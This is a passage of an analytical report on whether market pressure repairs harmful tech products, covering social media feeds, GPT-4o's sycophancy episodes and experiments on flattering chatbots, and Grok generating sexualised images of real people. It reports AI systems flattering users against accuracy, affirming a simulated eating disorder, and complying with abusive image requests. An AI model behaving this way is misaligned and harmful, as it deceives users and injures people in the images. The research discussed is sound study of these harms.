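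The model does not show how many real users are in this position. In the model, higher engagement can also mean that people are better off, as with the more useful feed. To tell which is happening, a company needs other evidence, such as whether people later say they were glad they had watched. LeCun told Russell in their 2019 exchange that Facebook had already stopped using time spent as a criterion, which would avoid the mistake in this example. Using shares or comments instead could have the same weakness if people also share and comment on impulse.

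### What students would pay for everyone to quit

Poor self-control cannot fully explain why people keep using these feeds, because some people use a platform after careful thought and still wish it did not exist. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) ran experiments with real money at stake among American college students who used TikTok and Instagram. They compared how students valued leaving a platform by themselves with how they valued everyone leaving together.

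According to a brief on an early version of *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, students would need to be paid $59 to deactivate TikTok, and $47 to deactivate Instagram, if other people in their network kept using the app. But they would pay $28 to have everyone, including themselves, deactivate TikTok, and $10 for Instagram.

These figures can both be true of a typical TikTok user. If a world without TikTok is worth $0 to her, using it along with everyone else is worth −$28, because she would pay $28 for nobody to have it. Being the only person without it would be $59 worse than using it with everyone else, or −$87. Using TikTok is therefore her best choice while others use it, although she would prefer that nobody had it.

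| Situation | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses the app | $0 | $0 |
| Everyone uses it, including her | −$28 | −$10 |
| Everyone except her uses it | −$87 | −$57 |

For 100 such students, the usual measure of what consumers gain from a product would count TikTok as worth $59 to each, a total benefit of $5,900. Compared with a world without TikTok, the students are $2,800 worse off in total. The usual measure takes everyone else's use as given, so it counts a student's wish to avoid being left out as a benefit of TikTok, even though TikTok is the reason she would be left out.

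The students' answers suggest that people without TikTok are worse off when everyone around them has it. This is an externality, because each user makes life slightly worse for people who don't use the app. An ordinary network effect need not harm outsiders. For example, someone without a messaging app may be no worse off than before it existed.

The figures also help explain why a few people leaving does not lead most others to follow. Suppose the $87 cost of being left out falls in proportion to the number of other users, so that it would be $43.50 if half of them left. Suppose also that using TikTok remains worth −$28 however many others use it. A student would then be better off leaving only once fewer than about 32% of the others remained, since 28 ÷ 87 is 0.32. For Instagram, the share would have to fall below about 18%. In practice, TikTok would probably become less enjoyable as her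 friends left, so she might leave sooner. But the first students to quit would still face the full cost of being left out, and their leaving would barely affect the company.

Averages hide differences between students. The same brief found that 64% of active TikTok users and 48% of active Instagram users were worse off because the product existed. *I'll pay money to get rid of social media*, which discusses the 2024 version of the paper, gives 60% and 46%. Many students benefited in both versions, but the published article still found that both apps reduced welfare overall after including the harm to non-users.

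Brookings' *Product market traps in social media* reports that large numbers of college students used platforms they wished did not exist. College students are an unusual group, since many live close together and arrange their social lives on the same few apps. It is also hard to say what life without TikTok would be like, and another app might soon replace it. Even so, a student may have good reason to open a feed every day while knowing exactly what is wrong with it.

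### Competition between feeds

More competition could help with the feed itself. If outside companies could rank Instagram's posts, a user could change her feed without losing touch with anyone. A company that charged a subscription would have revenue that didn't depend on how long she stayed, so it could sell her a feed that stopped after 20 minutes.

Meta would have to give these rivals access to its posts, and probably to data about the user, since a recommender without that data will make poor suggestions. Meta has little commercial reason to do this voluntarily. Many users would also stay with the default, as three-quarters of MovieLens users did when they could choose between algorithms.

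A rival feed might also win customers by being more entertaining, even if it gradually worsened their mood or distorted their opinions. A student who stays on Instagram only because everyone else is there would enjoy it more if its feed were ranked better, but she would still have to be on it.

Competition between whole platforms could even discourage improvements. When their Facebook or Instagram feeds became less interesting, some participants in the 2020 experiment opened TikTok or YouTube instead. A company that makes its product less compelling for its users' benefit risks losing their time to a more compelling one.

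This risk is smaller for some repairs than for others. In another part of the 2020 project, researchers removed all reshared posts from some people's Facebook feeds. Content from untrustworthy sources fell by 30.6%, according to the Annenberg School. These participants spent only about 5% less time on Facebook than those with an unchanged feed (64% more than the average user, compared with 73% more), and Iyer reports no significant shift to other social media. However, people without reshared posts also knew less about the news.

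*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested several new rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X, including one that promoted posts likely to appeal across political divides and demoted toxic ones. On average, the rankings reduced the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the opposing one by about 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale. Daily use fell by about 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, and rose by about 19 seconds on X. The benefit and the changes in use were both small, and the researchers could not alter the feeds in mobile apps.

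Companies may not adopt or keep such changes even when they cost little. Facebook's emergency measures of 2020 had probably reduced the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources, but Meta later withdrew them. Bagchi and colleagues cite claims by some Facebook employees, in internal documents and interviews, that the company did so for the sake of growth. Those claims don't prove the motive. But much of the benefit of less misinformation goes to society as a whole, so a company may earn nothing from its own users by reducing it.

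### What the law has changed

Users had not obtained a choice of feed by leaving platforms, but European Union law now requires one. Under the Digital Services Act, the largest platforms must offer at least one version of their recommender systems that does not rely on profiling, which means using personal data to infer what someone is like or wants. Platforms can comply by, for example, offering a chronological feed of posts from accounts the person follows.

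A company can offer this choice and still make it hard to keep. The Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta over the way Facebook and Instagram presented it, and in October 2025 a court in Amsterdam ruled against the company. The apps returned people who had chosen a feed without profiling to the profiled one. The court ordered Meta to give Dutch users a direct choice and to respect it when they reopened the app. Some of the people Eslami and colleagues interviewed a decade earlier complained that Facebook kept moving the setting for sorting their feed by date. They used the site less, partly because such changes frustrated them.

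The ruling makes it easier for people to act on a preference they already have. It is not evidence of how many people have that preference, and neither is the 2020 experiment, because researchers assigned those participants to the chronological feed. Some people who choose such a feed will probably find it dull and switch back. Others may want a dull feed because it is easier to put down.

In the United States, the legal pressure comes mainly from people who say the platforms harmed them. Brookings (2026) describes thousands of lawsuits that accuse social media companies of deliberately designing addictive products. In March 2026, a decision in one of these, *K.G.M. v. Meta*, held Meta and Google liable for doing so. State and federal legislators have also proposed or passed measures against design features they consider addictive.

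Such liability means that engagement can lose companies money as well as earn it, even while users stay and advertisers are satisfied. How much safer the products become will depend on what companies change in response. A warning screen might help a company in court without changing anyone's habits, while a feed that stopped at a time the user had chosen would directly address the self-control problem.

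Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) recommend in *Digital addiction* that policymakers consider measures to help people act on their own long-run preferences. One example is the limits in their experiment, which people set for themselves and which substantially reduced their social media use. A company that sells advertising has little reason to promote such a tool unless a law or the threat of damages gives it one.

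## GPT-4o: users who wanted a flattering model back

Social media companies mostly infer what people want from what they click and watch. OpenAI can also ask, because ChatGPT lets users rate answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In April 2025 OpenAI used these ratings to train an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and the result was so sycophantic that the company withdrew it within days. Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Training on ratings had this result even though one might expect ratings to steer a company towards better products than time spent does. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT altogether that August, many customers demanded it back.

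### The update of April 2025

OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It gave a fuller account on May 2, 2025, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. In the last stage of training, the model writes responses to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals measure things like whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

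The April update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company initially thought that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how this can happen. A woman asks whether she should resign tomorrow and live on her savings while she writes a novel. The main signal scores an honest reply at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.6, while users' ratings score the honest reply at 0.5 and the flattering one at 0.8. If ratings make up a quarter of the total score, the honest reply wins by 0.725 to 0.65. If they make up half, the flattering reply wins by 0.70 to 0.65. Two changes that each gave a quarter of the total score to ratings would look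 harmless in separate tests, but together they would make the flattering reply win.

OpenAI's automated tests of the update generally looked good before release, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. But some of the experienced staff who talk to each new model before launch said its behavior "felt" slightly off. Some of them were more worried about its tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but had no pre-release test for it.

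OpenAI therefore had to weigh its users' approval against a few specialists' unease. It launched because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. A firm that cared only about market pressure would probably have done the same, because its best evidence indicated that customers preferred the new version.

### Why OpenAI withdrew it

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. It monitored early use and feedback over the weekend and concluded by Sunday that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

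By then people were complaining publicly. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user objected that the model called people brilliant, visionary and sometimes divine, and described this as manipulation. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts a more serious case, first reported by Bloomberg, in which someone pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, which ChatGPT supplied. Because the illness was invented, the person could see that the reply was dangerous, but someone with a real eating disorder might have been grateful for it and given it a thumbs-up.

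Lost customers are an unlikely explanation for the reversal. Neither of OpenAI's accounts mentions cancelled subscriptions or falling use, and a weekend is very little time for either to show up. OpenAI ends the first account by thanking everyone who had spoken up, and in the second it says such behavior can raise safety concerns, including about mental health and impulsive actions. Public complaints and the company's own judgment are likelier causes, but they are hard to separate because the complaints may have made OpenAI take its testers' doubts more seriously. It may also have feared losing customers later.

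Oddly, people liked the update in a trial but complained about it days later. The complaints may have come from a minority whose dislike didn't show in the trial's average results. The trial may also have been too short, since OpenAI admitted it had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Flattery may also be easier to recognise when it is addressed to somebody else. A man who reads that his business plan is brilliant may believe it, but he will be more suspicious when he sees the same praise for a stranger's terrible plan.

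The reversal was a real repair because it removed the more sycophantic version instead of hiding its faults. OpenAI also promised to add sycophancy tests and to block launches over behavior or personality problems even when user trials go well. This would give less weight to those trials, one of the main ways OpenAI learns what its customers want.

### The return of GPT-4o in August 2025

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that the company reversed the decision within 24 hours because of overwhelming requests from paying customers. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that OpenAI restored the model only for paying subscribers, and that some people had grown attached to the model, which was known for its people-pleasing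 style.

OpenAI (2026) later gave two reasons for the protest. Some subscribers needed more time to switch to another model for work such as generating creative ideas, and they preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth.

These customers had far more power over OpenAI than a student has over TikTok, because they paid for a subscription and could cancel it and switch to another company's chatbot. OpenAI published no cancellation figures, so nobody outside the company knows whether people were leaving or only threatening to. OpenAI responded even faster than it had in April, and this time the pressure clearly came from its customers.

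That pressure restored a product that people liked, partly for a quality closely related to the flattery that OpenAI had tried to correct in April. It did not obviously make ChatGPT safer. But the protesters were not asking for the April update, which OpenAI had already replaced with an earlier version that it described as more balanced.

OpenAI said feedback from these users had directly shaped its newer models, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which offered a "Friendly" style and controls for warmth and enthusiasm. A warm model doesn't have to be sycophantic, since it can still tell users they are wrong. But if users turn up the warmth because they want more agreement, the company will have a commercial reason to supply that too.

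### Retirement in February 2026

On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. It said the newer models had made the necessary improvements and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

The 0.1% figure understates how popular the model was among those who could use it. Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026) notes that only paid subscribers could select a model at the time. If one user in twenty paid, the same group would be 2% of those able to choose GPT-4o. The group could also be large, since 0.1% of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week in April 2025 would be 500,000.

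Some users were very upset. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, reported on people who were trying to recreate the model before it disappeared. This time OpenAI went ahead and removed it from ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, GPT-4o remained available through the company's API, which lets developers use its models in their own software.

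The two outcomes fit the fourth of the five steps, which compares the cost of users' response with the cost of a repair. In August, OpenAI could restore GPT-4o quickly and retain paying customers who might otherwise have left. By February, most people had moved to GPT-5.2, so OpenAI had less income to lose by refusing to keep GPT-4o. OpenAI had made the newer model warmer in response to the earlier protest, so its decision to retire GPT-4o is not evidence that customers had turned against flattery.

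### Flattery or familiarity

People who wanted GPT-4o back may have wanted a model they could predict. A novelist, for example, might have spent a year learning which prompts get useful criticism from it. A replacement that is better on average could still ruin her routine, because she would no longer know how the model will respond.

The August protest can be read as support for the argument that users punish unpredictability. OpenAI surprised users by changing the product overnight, and they objected at once. The company itself reported that users needed more time to adapt, which suggests that at least some of them were objecting to the suddenness of the change.

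But a man who is used to hearing that his ideas are excellent may think the model is broken when it answers him honestly. He and the novelist would both ask OpenAI to bring GPT-4o back, and the company could not tell from their requests which of them wanted a reliable tool and which wanted praise.

OpenAI did more for users who missed the warmth than for those who wanted continuity. It added the settings for tone, but on March 11, 2026, it retired GPT-5.1, one of the models it had shaped around these users' feedback. The tone has also kept changing. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe a later model, GPT-5.3 Instant, as directly reflecting users' feedback on tone, relevance and conversational flow.

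Many users also dislike flattery. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examines online discussions in which people complained that ChatGPT would validate any position, so its approval meant nothing. Some lost motivation when they realised that empty praise had made them confident in their work. Others valued the validation and said it had helped their mental health. In about 1.3% of the discussions, people reported that sycophancy had damaged trust. This figure covers only people who chose to write about the subject online, so it is not an estimate for all ChatGPT users.

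### Experiments on flattering advice

Experiments can separate flattery from familiarity, because participants have no history with the chatbot. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran the best-known ones, published in *Science* as *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first tested 11 AI models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a dispute. The community had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average.

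The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four such disputes and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Half of the chatbots were sycophantic and half were not. The table shows how much the sycophantic replies changed people's judgments, compared with the critical ones.

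| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, varying how human the reply sounded | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined dispute, varying whether the reply supposedly came from a person or an AI | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +25% | −10% |

In the live chat, people who received sycophantic replies rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to do things such as apologise. In an exploratory analysis of the messages participants wrote to the other person, 50% of those written after sycophantic replies contained an apology or an admission of fault, compared with 75% of those written after critical replies.

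People still preferred the flattery. Across the experiments, they rated the quality of sycophantic replies about 9% to 15% higher. In the live chat, they also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions. Many described it as objective, fair or honest. In the preprint of the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), participants mentioned objectivity about as often after talking to the sycophantic chatbot as after talking to the critical one.

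This is a serious problem for the first of the five steps, in which users notice the fault. Participants could see that the chatbot agreed with them, but they had little way of knowing that it would have agreed whatever they had done. The person still waiting for an apology might have noticed something wrong, but was not the customer. The harm is therefore partly an externality, and the user may be entirely satisfied.

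The experiments have important limits. Participants said how likely they were to return, but the researchers did not observe whether they did, and each participant had only one conversation. The researchers had also instructed the comparison chatbot to treat the user's actions as unreasonable, unjustified and morally unacceptable. Some of the difference could therefore come from people's dislike of being told off, and some of the effect on their judgment could come from the criticism rather than the flattery. Cheng and colleagues acknowledged that they had no neutral baseline, and explained that participants often took supposedly neutral replies as agreement.

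### Comparisons with a neutral chatbot

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) did compare a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one, which presented several perspectives without taking sides. Two of the researchers, Myra Cheng and Cinoo Lee, had also worked on the earlier experiments, so the study is not a fully independent check.

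In one of the studies, 500 people had short conversations with three unlabelled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one that challenged their views, then picked the one they most wanted to keep talking to. A majority, 54.6%, chose the sycophantic chatbot, compared with about a third expected by chance. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Because the options included a neutral chatbot, the preference for flattery does not depend on comparing it with a hostile alternative.

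A company that could offer only one of these chatbots would probably offer the sycophantic one. But 45.4% of people preferred one of the others, which is a large group for a rival to serve. People who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice.

The evidence on harm is more mixed. In a three-week study of 1,364 people, users of a sycophantic chatbot became slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions than users of a neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They did not spend less time with other people or become significantly more certain of their views. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, one sycophantic conversation did not make them blame the other person in a conflict more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a neutral conversation did. This partly challenges the findings of Cheng and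 colleagues. The experiment did not test the same outcomes, since a person can feel more in the right without blaming anyone else more, but it suggests that their critical chatbot may account for some of the large differences they found.

In a more independent test, *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) of Duke University gave one model, GPT-5.4-mini, different instructions to produce four chatbots: an "objective" one that put accuracy ahead of agreement, the default, one mildly sycophantic and one strongly sycophantic. They asked each chatbot factual questions, then repeatedly challenged its answers. Under this pressure, the objective chatbot was right 81.9% of the time, the default 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic one 8.7%.

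In two further studies, 200 people discussed policy questions, such as whether to ban single-use plastics, with one of the chatbots, and 198 others used one for feedback on emails they had written. Participants found the objective chatbot less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and trusted it less than the default. However, the sycophantic chatbots did no better than the default on any of these ratings. The quality of the finished emails did not differ significantly between chatbots, so the objective one had little visible benefit to make up for its lower ratings.

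*Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) also reports that flattery appeals to people only up to a point. Trust in the AI and its perceived competence rose as replies went from critical to neutral or mildly affirming, then fell when the replies became openly sycophantic.

These results fit the April episode fairly well. Customers may punish a company for extreme flattery, as OpenAI discovered, but they also give lower ratings to a chatbot that firmly corrects them. A company that follows their ratings would probably settle between the two. In Naveed and Fain's test, the default model was already in that range, and under pressure it answered wrongly about 40% of the time, compared with about 18% for the objective model.

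### When customers reward truthfulness

In *Truthful AI* (2021), published more than a year before ChatGPT, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues considered whether markets would solve this kind of problem. They began with the optimistic case, in which customers want truthful AI and firms compete to build it and to prove that they have. The firms' advertising then makes customers care more about truthfulness, which strengthens the competition.

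Evans and colleagues thought this plausible but far from inevitable. They expected markets to reward truthfulness most reliably where society already expected it from AI and where customers noticed it and used it to choose between systems. Even then, they expected firms to supply too little of it. Research on truthful systems would benefit rivals as well as the firm that paid for it, and some of the benefits of truthful AI, such as greater general trust, would go to society as a whole. Customers would also fail to detect some falsehoods, so they could not easily pay to avoid them. Evans and colleagues compared this to corruption, which remains common in many countries even though customers presumably prefer honest companies.

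They also warned that training AI on feedback such as clicks could produce falsehoods optimised to succeed, perhaps without the developers knowing. The April update came close to this. OpenAI trained the model on thumbs-up ratings rather than clicks, and did not recognise the extent of the problem until after release.

The two GPT-4o episodes and the experiments broadly support the prediction about salience. In April, the flattery was so extreme that it became the main thing people discussed about the update, and OpenAI removed it within days. Flattery was much less conspicuous in the live chats that Cheng and colleagues studied, and participants preferred it. In August, customers noticed the loss of a familiar, warm model and pressed OpenAI to restore it. People may sincerely value truthfulness in all these cases, and Naveed and Fain cite an international survey in which people mentioned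 it more often than any other value they wanted from AI. But a user cannot act on that preference if the honest and flattering answers both look truthful to her.

In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether making the fault visible helps. They studied 2,610 people who discussed real conflicts with a sycophantic chatbot. Some saw a banner throughout the conversation warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. For others, the banner added that this had been shown to harm people's relationships and well-being.

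Both warnings made people trust the chatbot slightly less and feel less inclined to use it again, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. This is a small amount of market pressure, but in the direction Evans and colleagues would predict. The warnings did not reliably change how far people thought they were in the right or how willing they were to repair the relationship, so users who knew about the fault and minded it a little were still about as susceptible to it as users who had not been warned.

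These participants had only one chatbot, so they could not use the warning to choose a better one. The prediction in *Truthful AI* is about customers who can compare options. A closer test would repeat the experiment in which 500 people chose among three chatbots, but first show participants how often each chatbot agrees with users who are wrong. If most participants still chose the sycophantic chatbot, publishing such scores would do little to make honest chatbots more profitable.

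## Grok's image editing: harm to people who were not the users

Much of the harm from a flattering chatbot falls on its user, who has at least some chance of noticing. In late 2025 and early 2026, people used Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to turn photographs of real people into sexualised images without their consent. This harm was a clear externality, because it fell on the people in the photographs while the users got what they asked for.

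Grok followed its users' instructions, so the fault had little to do with opacity or unpredictability. A more predictable and controllable version would have suited these users even better. Market pressure could still have prevented the harm, but only if someone whose money xAI wanted had objected on the victims' behalf.

### The images and the restrictions

xAI also owned the social network X, where Grok has a public account that answers users' requests. Just before Christmas 2025, Grok acquired a button for editing any picture on X, according to an AFP report in Antena 3's *UE interzice aplicațiile care „dezbracă” oameni*. Interest exploded on December 31, after Musk shared a picture of himself in a bikini that Grok had made. In the nine days to January 8, Grok's account posted over 4.4 million images, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine days, as Conger, Freedman and Thompson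 (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, reported for the New York Times. They gave two estimates of how many were sexualised, their own and one by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a research and campaign group.

| | New York Times | Center for Countering Digital Hate |
|---|---|---|
| Images examined | 525,000, posted January 1–7 | Random sample of 20,000, from December 29 to January 8 |
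| What counted | Sexualised images of women | Sexualised images of men, women or children |
| Share of images | At least 41% | About 65% |
| Estimated total | 1.8 million | Just over 3 million |

The Center found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and estimated a total of more than 23,000. Because the sample contained so few, the true total could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000, allowing for sampling error alone. Musk said he knew of "literally zero" naked underage images made by Grok, according to The Jerusalem Post. The Center's definition did not require nudity, so his statement and its estimate could both be true.

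Both totals count sexualised images whether or not the people in them had consented, and some users may have edited pictures of themselves. But the totals leave out everything people made privately in Grok's separate app and website. The estimates are rough, but even by the lower one, the abuse was enormous in scale.

X and xAI then restricted Grok in stages.

| Date | Restriction | Pressure that came before it |
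|---|---|---|
| January 8, 2026 | X limits Grok's image creation to paying users | Complaints from people pictured; a demand from Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, for an explanation by January 9 |
| Mid-January | X says nobody can use Grok's account to make images of real people in revealing clothing | Ofcom's formal investigation, opened on January 12; a European Commission order to keep documents about Grok |
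| Around the same time, according to Ofcom | xAI blocks such images in the separate Grok service | Contact from Ofcom |
| By October 14 | xAI blocks pornographic images, and sexually explicit chats with Grok's "companion" characters, for users in Britain | Further contact from Ofcom |

The first restriction made the design safer by considerably reducing the number of images. But an image does the same harm to the person in it whether or not its maker subscribes, and the limit also gave people a new reason to subscribe. After the second, stricter restriction, Conger and colleagues found that Grok's account ignored most requests of this kind, although it still produced somewhat less revealing images.

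The Times also reported on January 22 that the app and website still let people make sexual content in private. Fewer people see a private image, which helps the victim, but it is also harder for her, or for a researcher counting posts, to discover. Ofcom dates the block on the separate service to January, so either xAI introduced it after the Times checked or it did not work well. Reuters found that Grok still generated sexualised images even when users said explicitly that the subjects had not consented, according to CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content*.

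### Who pressed for the changes

The people in the images were among the first to object, but they had very little power. "Immediately delete this," one woman wrote on X on January 5. *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* (Mann, 2026) reports that Ofcom contacted X the same day. X introduced the first restriction one day before Ofcom's deadline. This timing doesn't prove that Ofcom caused the change, because X also faced bad publicity and questions from several other governments. Conger and colleagues describe an outcry from victims and regulators but don't mention advertisers or departing users.

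Republic World's *Musk’s Grok Chatbot Falls Behind as ChatGPT, Claude, and Gemini Surge Ahead* (2026) says that xAI limited the feature after a wave of international bans and restrictions, apparently imposed by governments. It gives no countries or dates, so it is hard to tell which of xAI's changes the bans might have prompted.

Ofcom credits its own engagement for the changes to the separate Grok service. A regulator has an interest in claiming such successes, but users' preferences can't easily explain the British restrictions, since xAI applied them specifically to people with British internet addresses. Ofcom got these changes even though a gap in British law had prevented it from investigating images made within that service.

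Apple and Google could have hurt xAI more quickly than any regulator by removing its apps from their stores, and three American senators asked them to. Apple had removed Tumblr in 2018 over sexualised images of children, and both companies had removed smaller apps that offered sexually exploitative images. But they kept X and Grok, Molla reports in *Grok has been climbing Apple and Google's app store rankings*.

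### Why users did not object

Someone who asked Grok for a sexualised picture of a colleague was not harmed himself, unlike the driver sent to a closed road. The first of the five steps therefore failed unless he thought about the colleague. If he did and still wanted the picture, the second step failed. Most of Grok's users were probably doing something else, and a student who asks it to summarise an article does not learn what it does to other people's photographs.

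Some people on X saw the images and were appalled, but if they stopped using X, it would do nothing for the victims. Leaving doesn't protect a victim either, because other people can still have pictures of her, and without an account she may find it harder to see and report what they have posted. She could achieve more by complaining to regulators and journalists.

### Grok's audience before, during and after

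If users had punished xAI, Grok's audience should have shrunk during the scandal. No single set of figures covers the whole period. Molla gives rankings in the app stores, Aigazine (2026) gives estimates from the analytics firm Similarweb, and Social Media Today gives those of a rival, AppMagic. SpaceX's *S-1/A* (2026), a document for investors, adds the company's own count of people using Grok's features. (SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, bought xAI in February 2026.)

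| Measure | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank in Apple's App Store | 44th (December 26) | 4th (soon after the first restriction) | |
| Rank in Google Play | 62nd | 13th | |
| Monthly downloads, Similarweb | 11 million (December) | 16 million (January) | |
| Monthly downloads, AppMagic | | Over 20 million (January) | 8.3 million (April) |
| Monthly users, SpaceX | 89 million (December 31) | | 117 million (March 31) |

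Similarweb's and AppMagic's estimates of January downloads differ by at least four million, so only figures in the same row are comparable. Both the rankings and Similarweb's estimates show Grok gaining new users while newspapers were reporting the abuse, so any boycott was too small to outweigh whatever was attracting people.

The images may not have attracted these users. January was Grok's fourth consecutive month of growth, according to Aigazine. Kantrowitz (2026) reports in *Grok Is Gaining on ChatGPT and Gemini* that its share of daily US chatbot app users had risen from 1.6% to 15.2% in a year. Most of that year came before the scandal. Christmas is also one of the most important periods for apps, according to GV's *Unboxing 2026*, because people are setting up new devices.

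Other chatbots were growing too. Appfigures' *Another Billion Dollar Month* (2026) reports that ChatGPT had its biggest month in January. But total downloads of the ten most popular apps rose by only 6% from December, while Similarweb's figures for Grok rose by over 40%, so a good month for apps in general explains little of Grok's rise. Grok's earlier growth or publicity could explain more. Publicity attracts curious people as well as those who want to misuse a product.

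The fall of nearly 60% by April is just as difficult to interpret. Social Media Today suggests that interest shrank because X had restricted some functions to paying users. If so, the fourth step worked in reverse, and xAI lost customers for making a repair. But disgust at the scandal could also have kept new users away once the initial curiosity passed. xAI was losing senior engineers and rebuilding much of its work at the time, and its rivals were improving, which may also have contributed.

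SpaceX reports that the number of people using Grok's features rose by 31% between the end of December and the end of March, which complicates both explanations. Downloads count only new installations, so an app can gain users while downloads fall if enough existing users stay. SpaceX also counts people who use Grok inside X and never install the separate app. Daily installation figures by country could show whether installations fell faster where xAI had imposed more restrictions.

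X may have benefited briefly. Its head of product announced on January 6 that a surge in traffic had produced the highest engagement in the company's history. He didn't mention the images, and a few days of unusually big news could also explain the surge.

### Advertisers and business customers

xAI also earns income from advertisers and businesses. Advertisers may not want their brands beside sexualised images of strangers, and a company choosing a chatbot for its staff has its own reputation to protect. Either could refuse to do business with xAI even if every user were happy. PC Gamer reports that SpaceX warned investors that Grok's less restricted modes might cause "user or advertiser backlash".

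X's advertising revenue fell by $100 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to Askhoma's *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*. That is roughly a fifth of an average quarter's sales in 2025, when X sold $1.8 billion of advertising. SpaceX blamed a temporary problem caused by an overhaul of its advertising tools. It had an obvious interest in that explanation, but the revenue figure doesn't show whether it was wrong. In the same quarter, revenue from subscriptions to Grok and X rose by $177 million, more than offsetting the loss.

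Twitter, as X was then called, earned $4.4 billion in 2022, about 90% of it from advertising, according to Social Media Today (2026). Its advertising sales had fallen by more than half before the Grok scandal. That fall had not made xAI cautious about releasing the image editor, and it left xAI with fewer advertisers to lose.

Few businesses use Grok, but probably not mainly because of the images. Republic World cites a survey in which only 7% of companies were actively using it, and says that most companies want help with coding or writing emails. Without an earlier figure, we can't tell whether any companies stopped using Grok after January. Anthropic, despite its emphasis on safety, agreed to pay Grok's owner, SpaceX, $15 billion a year to use its data centres. That is nearly five times what SpaceX's AI division earned in 2025. The deal was for computing power, not Grok, so it suggests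 that Grok's bad reputation did not spread to everything SpaceX sold.

The AI division could also keep operating while disappointing customers. In 2025 it lost $6.4 billion on revenue of $3.2 billion, so it spent about three dollars for every dollar it earned. A business in that position depends more on investors than on users and advertisers, at least until the investors want a profit.

### Penalties and rulings up to December 2026

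Legal claims may become the largest cost. The OECD's *SpaceX Faces Legal and Reputational Fallout Over Grok AI's Explicit Content* (2026) reports that SpaceX had set aside more than $500 million for possible litigation losses by May 2026. That is over five times the quarterly fall in advertising, but only part of the reserve relates to complaints about the images, according to Particle's *SpaceX Tells Investors Grok’s Loose Guardrails Create Legal Risk*.

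SpaceX also warned that it could lose access to some markets because of investigations. It was unclear whether this meant the whole company or only xAI, according to The Star's *Exclusive-SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026). The difference matters because the division that includes Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, earned $11.4 billion in 2025, and a government that could threaten Starlink would have far more influence over Grok than Grok's users do.

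The main investigations were slow to produce rulings. On October 14, nine months after opening its case, Ofcom was still deciding whether X had broken the law. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. Mann explains that in the most serious cases it can also ask a court to make advertisers and payment companies withdraw from a platform. The law could therefore force a boycott that advertisers had not organised themselves.

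The European Commission's investigation under the Digital Services Act also had no outcome by December 3, when Suzanne Vergnolle discussed it in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026). The European Union fined X €120 million in December 2025, but for earlier infringements. In July 2026, the EU accepted X's proposed remedies for those infringements, according to Satellifacts' *DSA* (2026).

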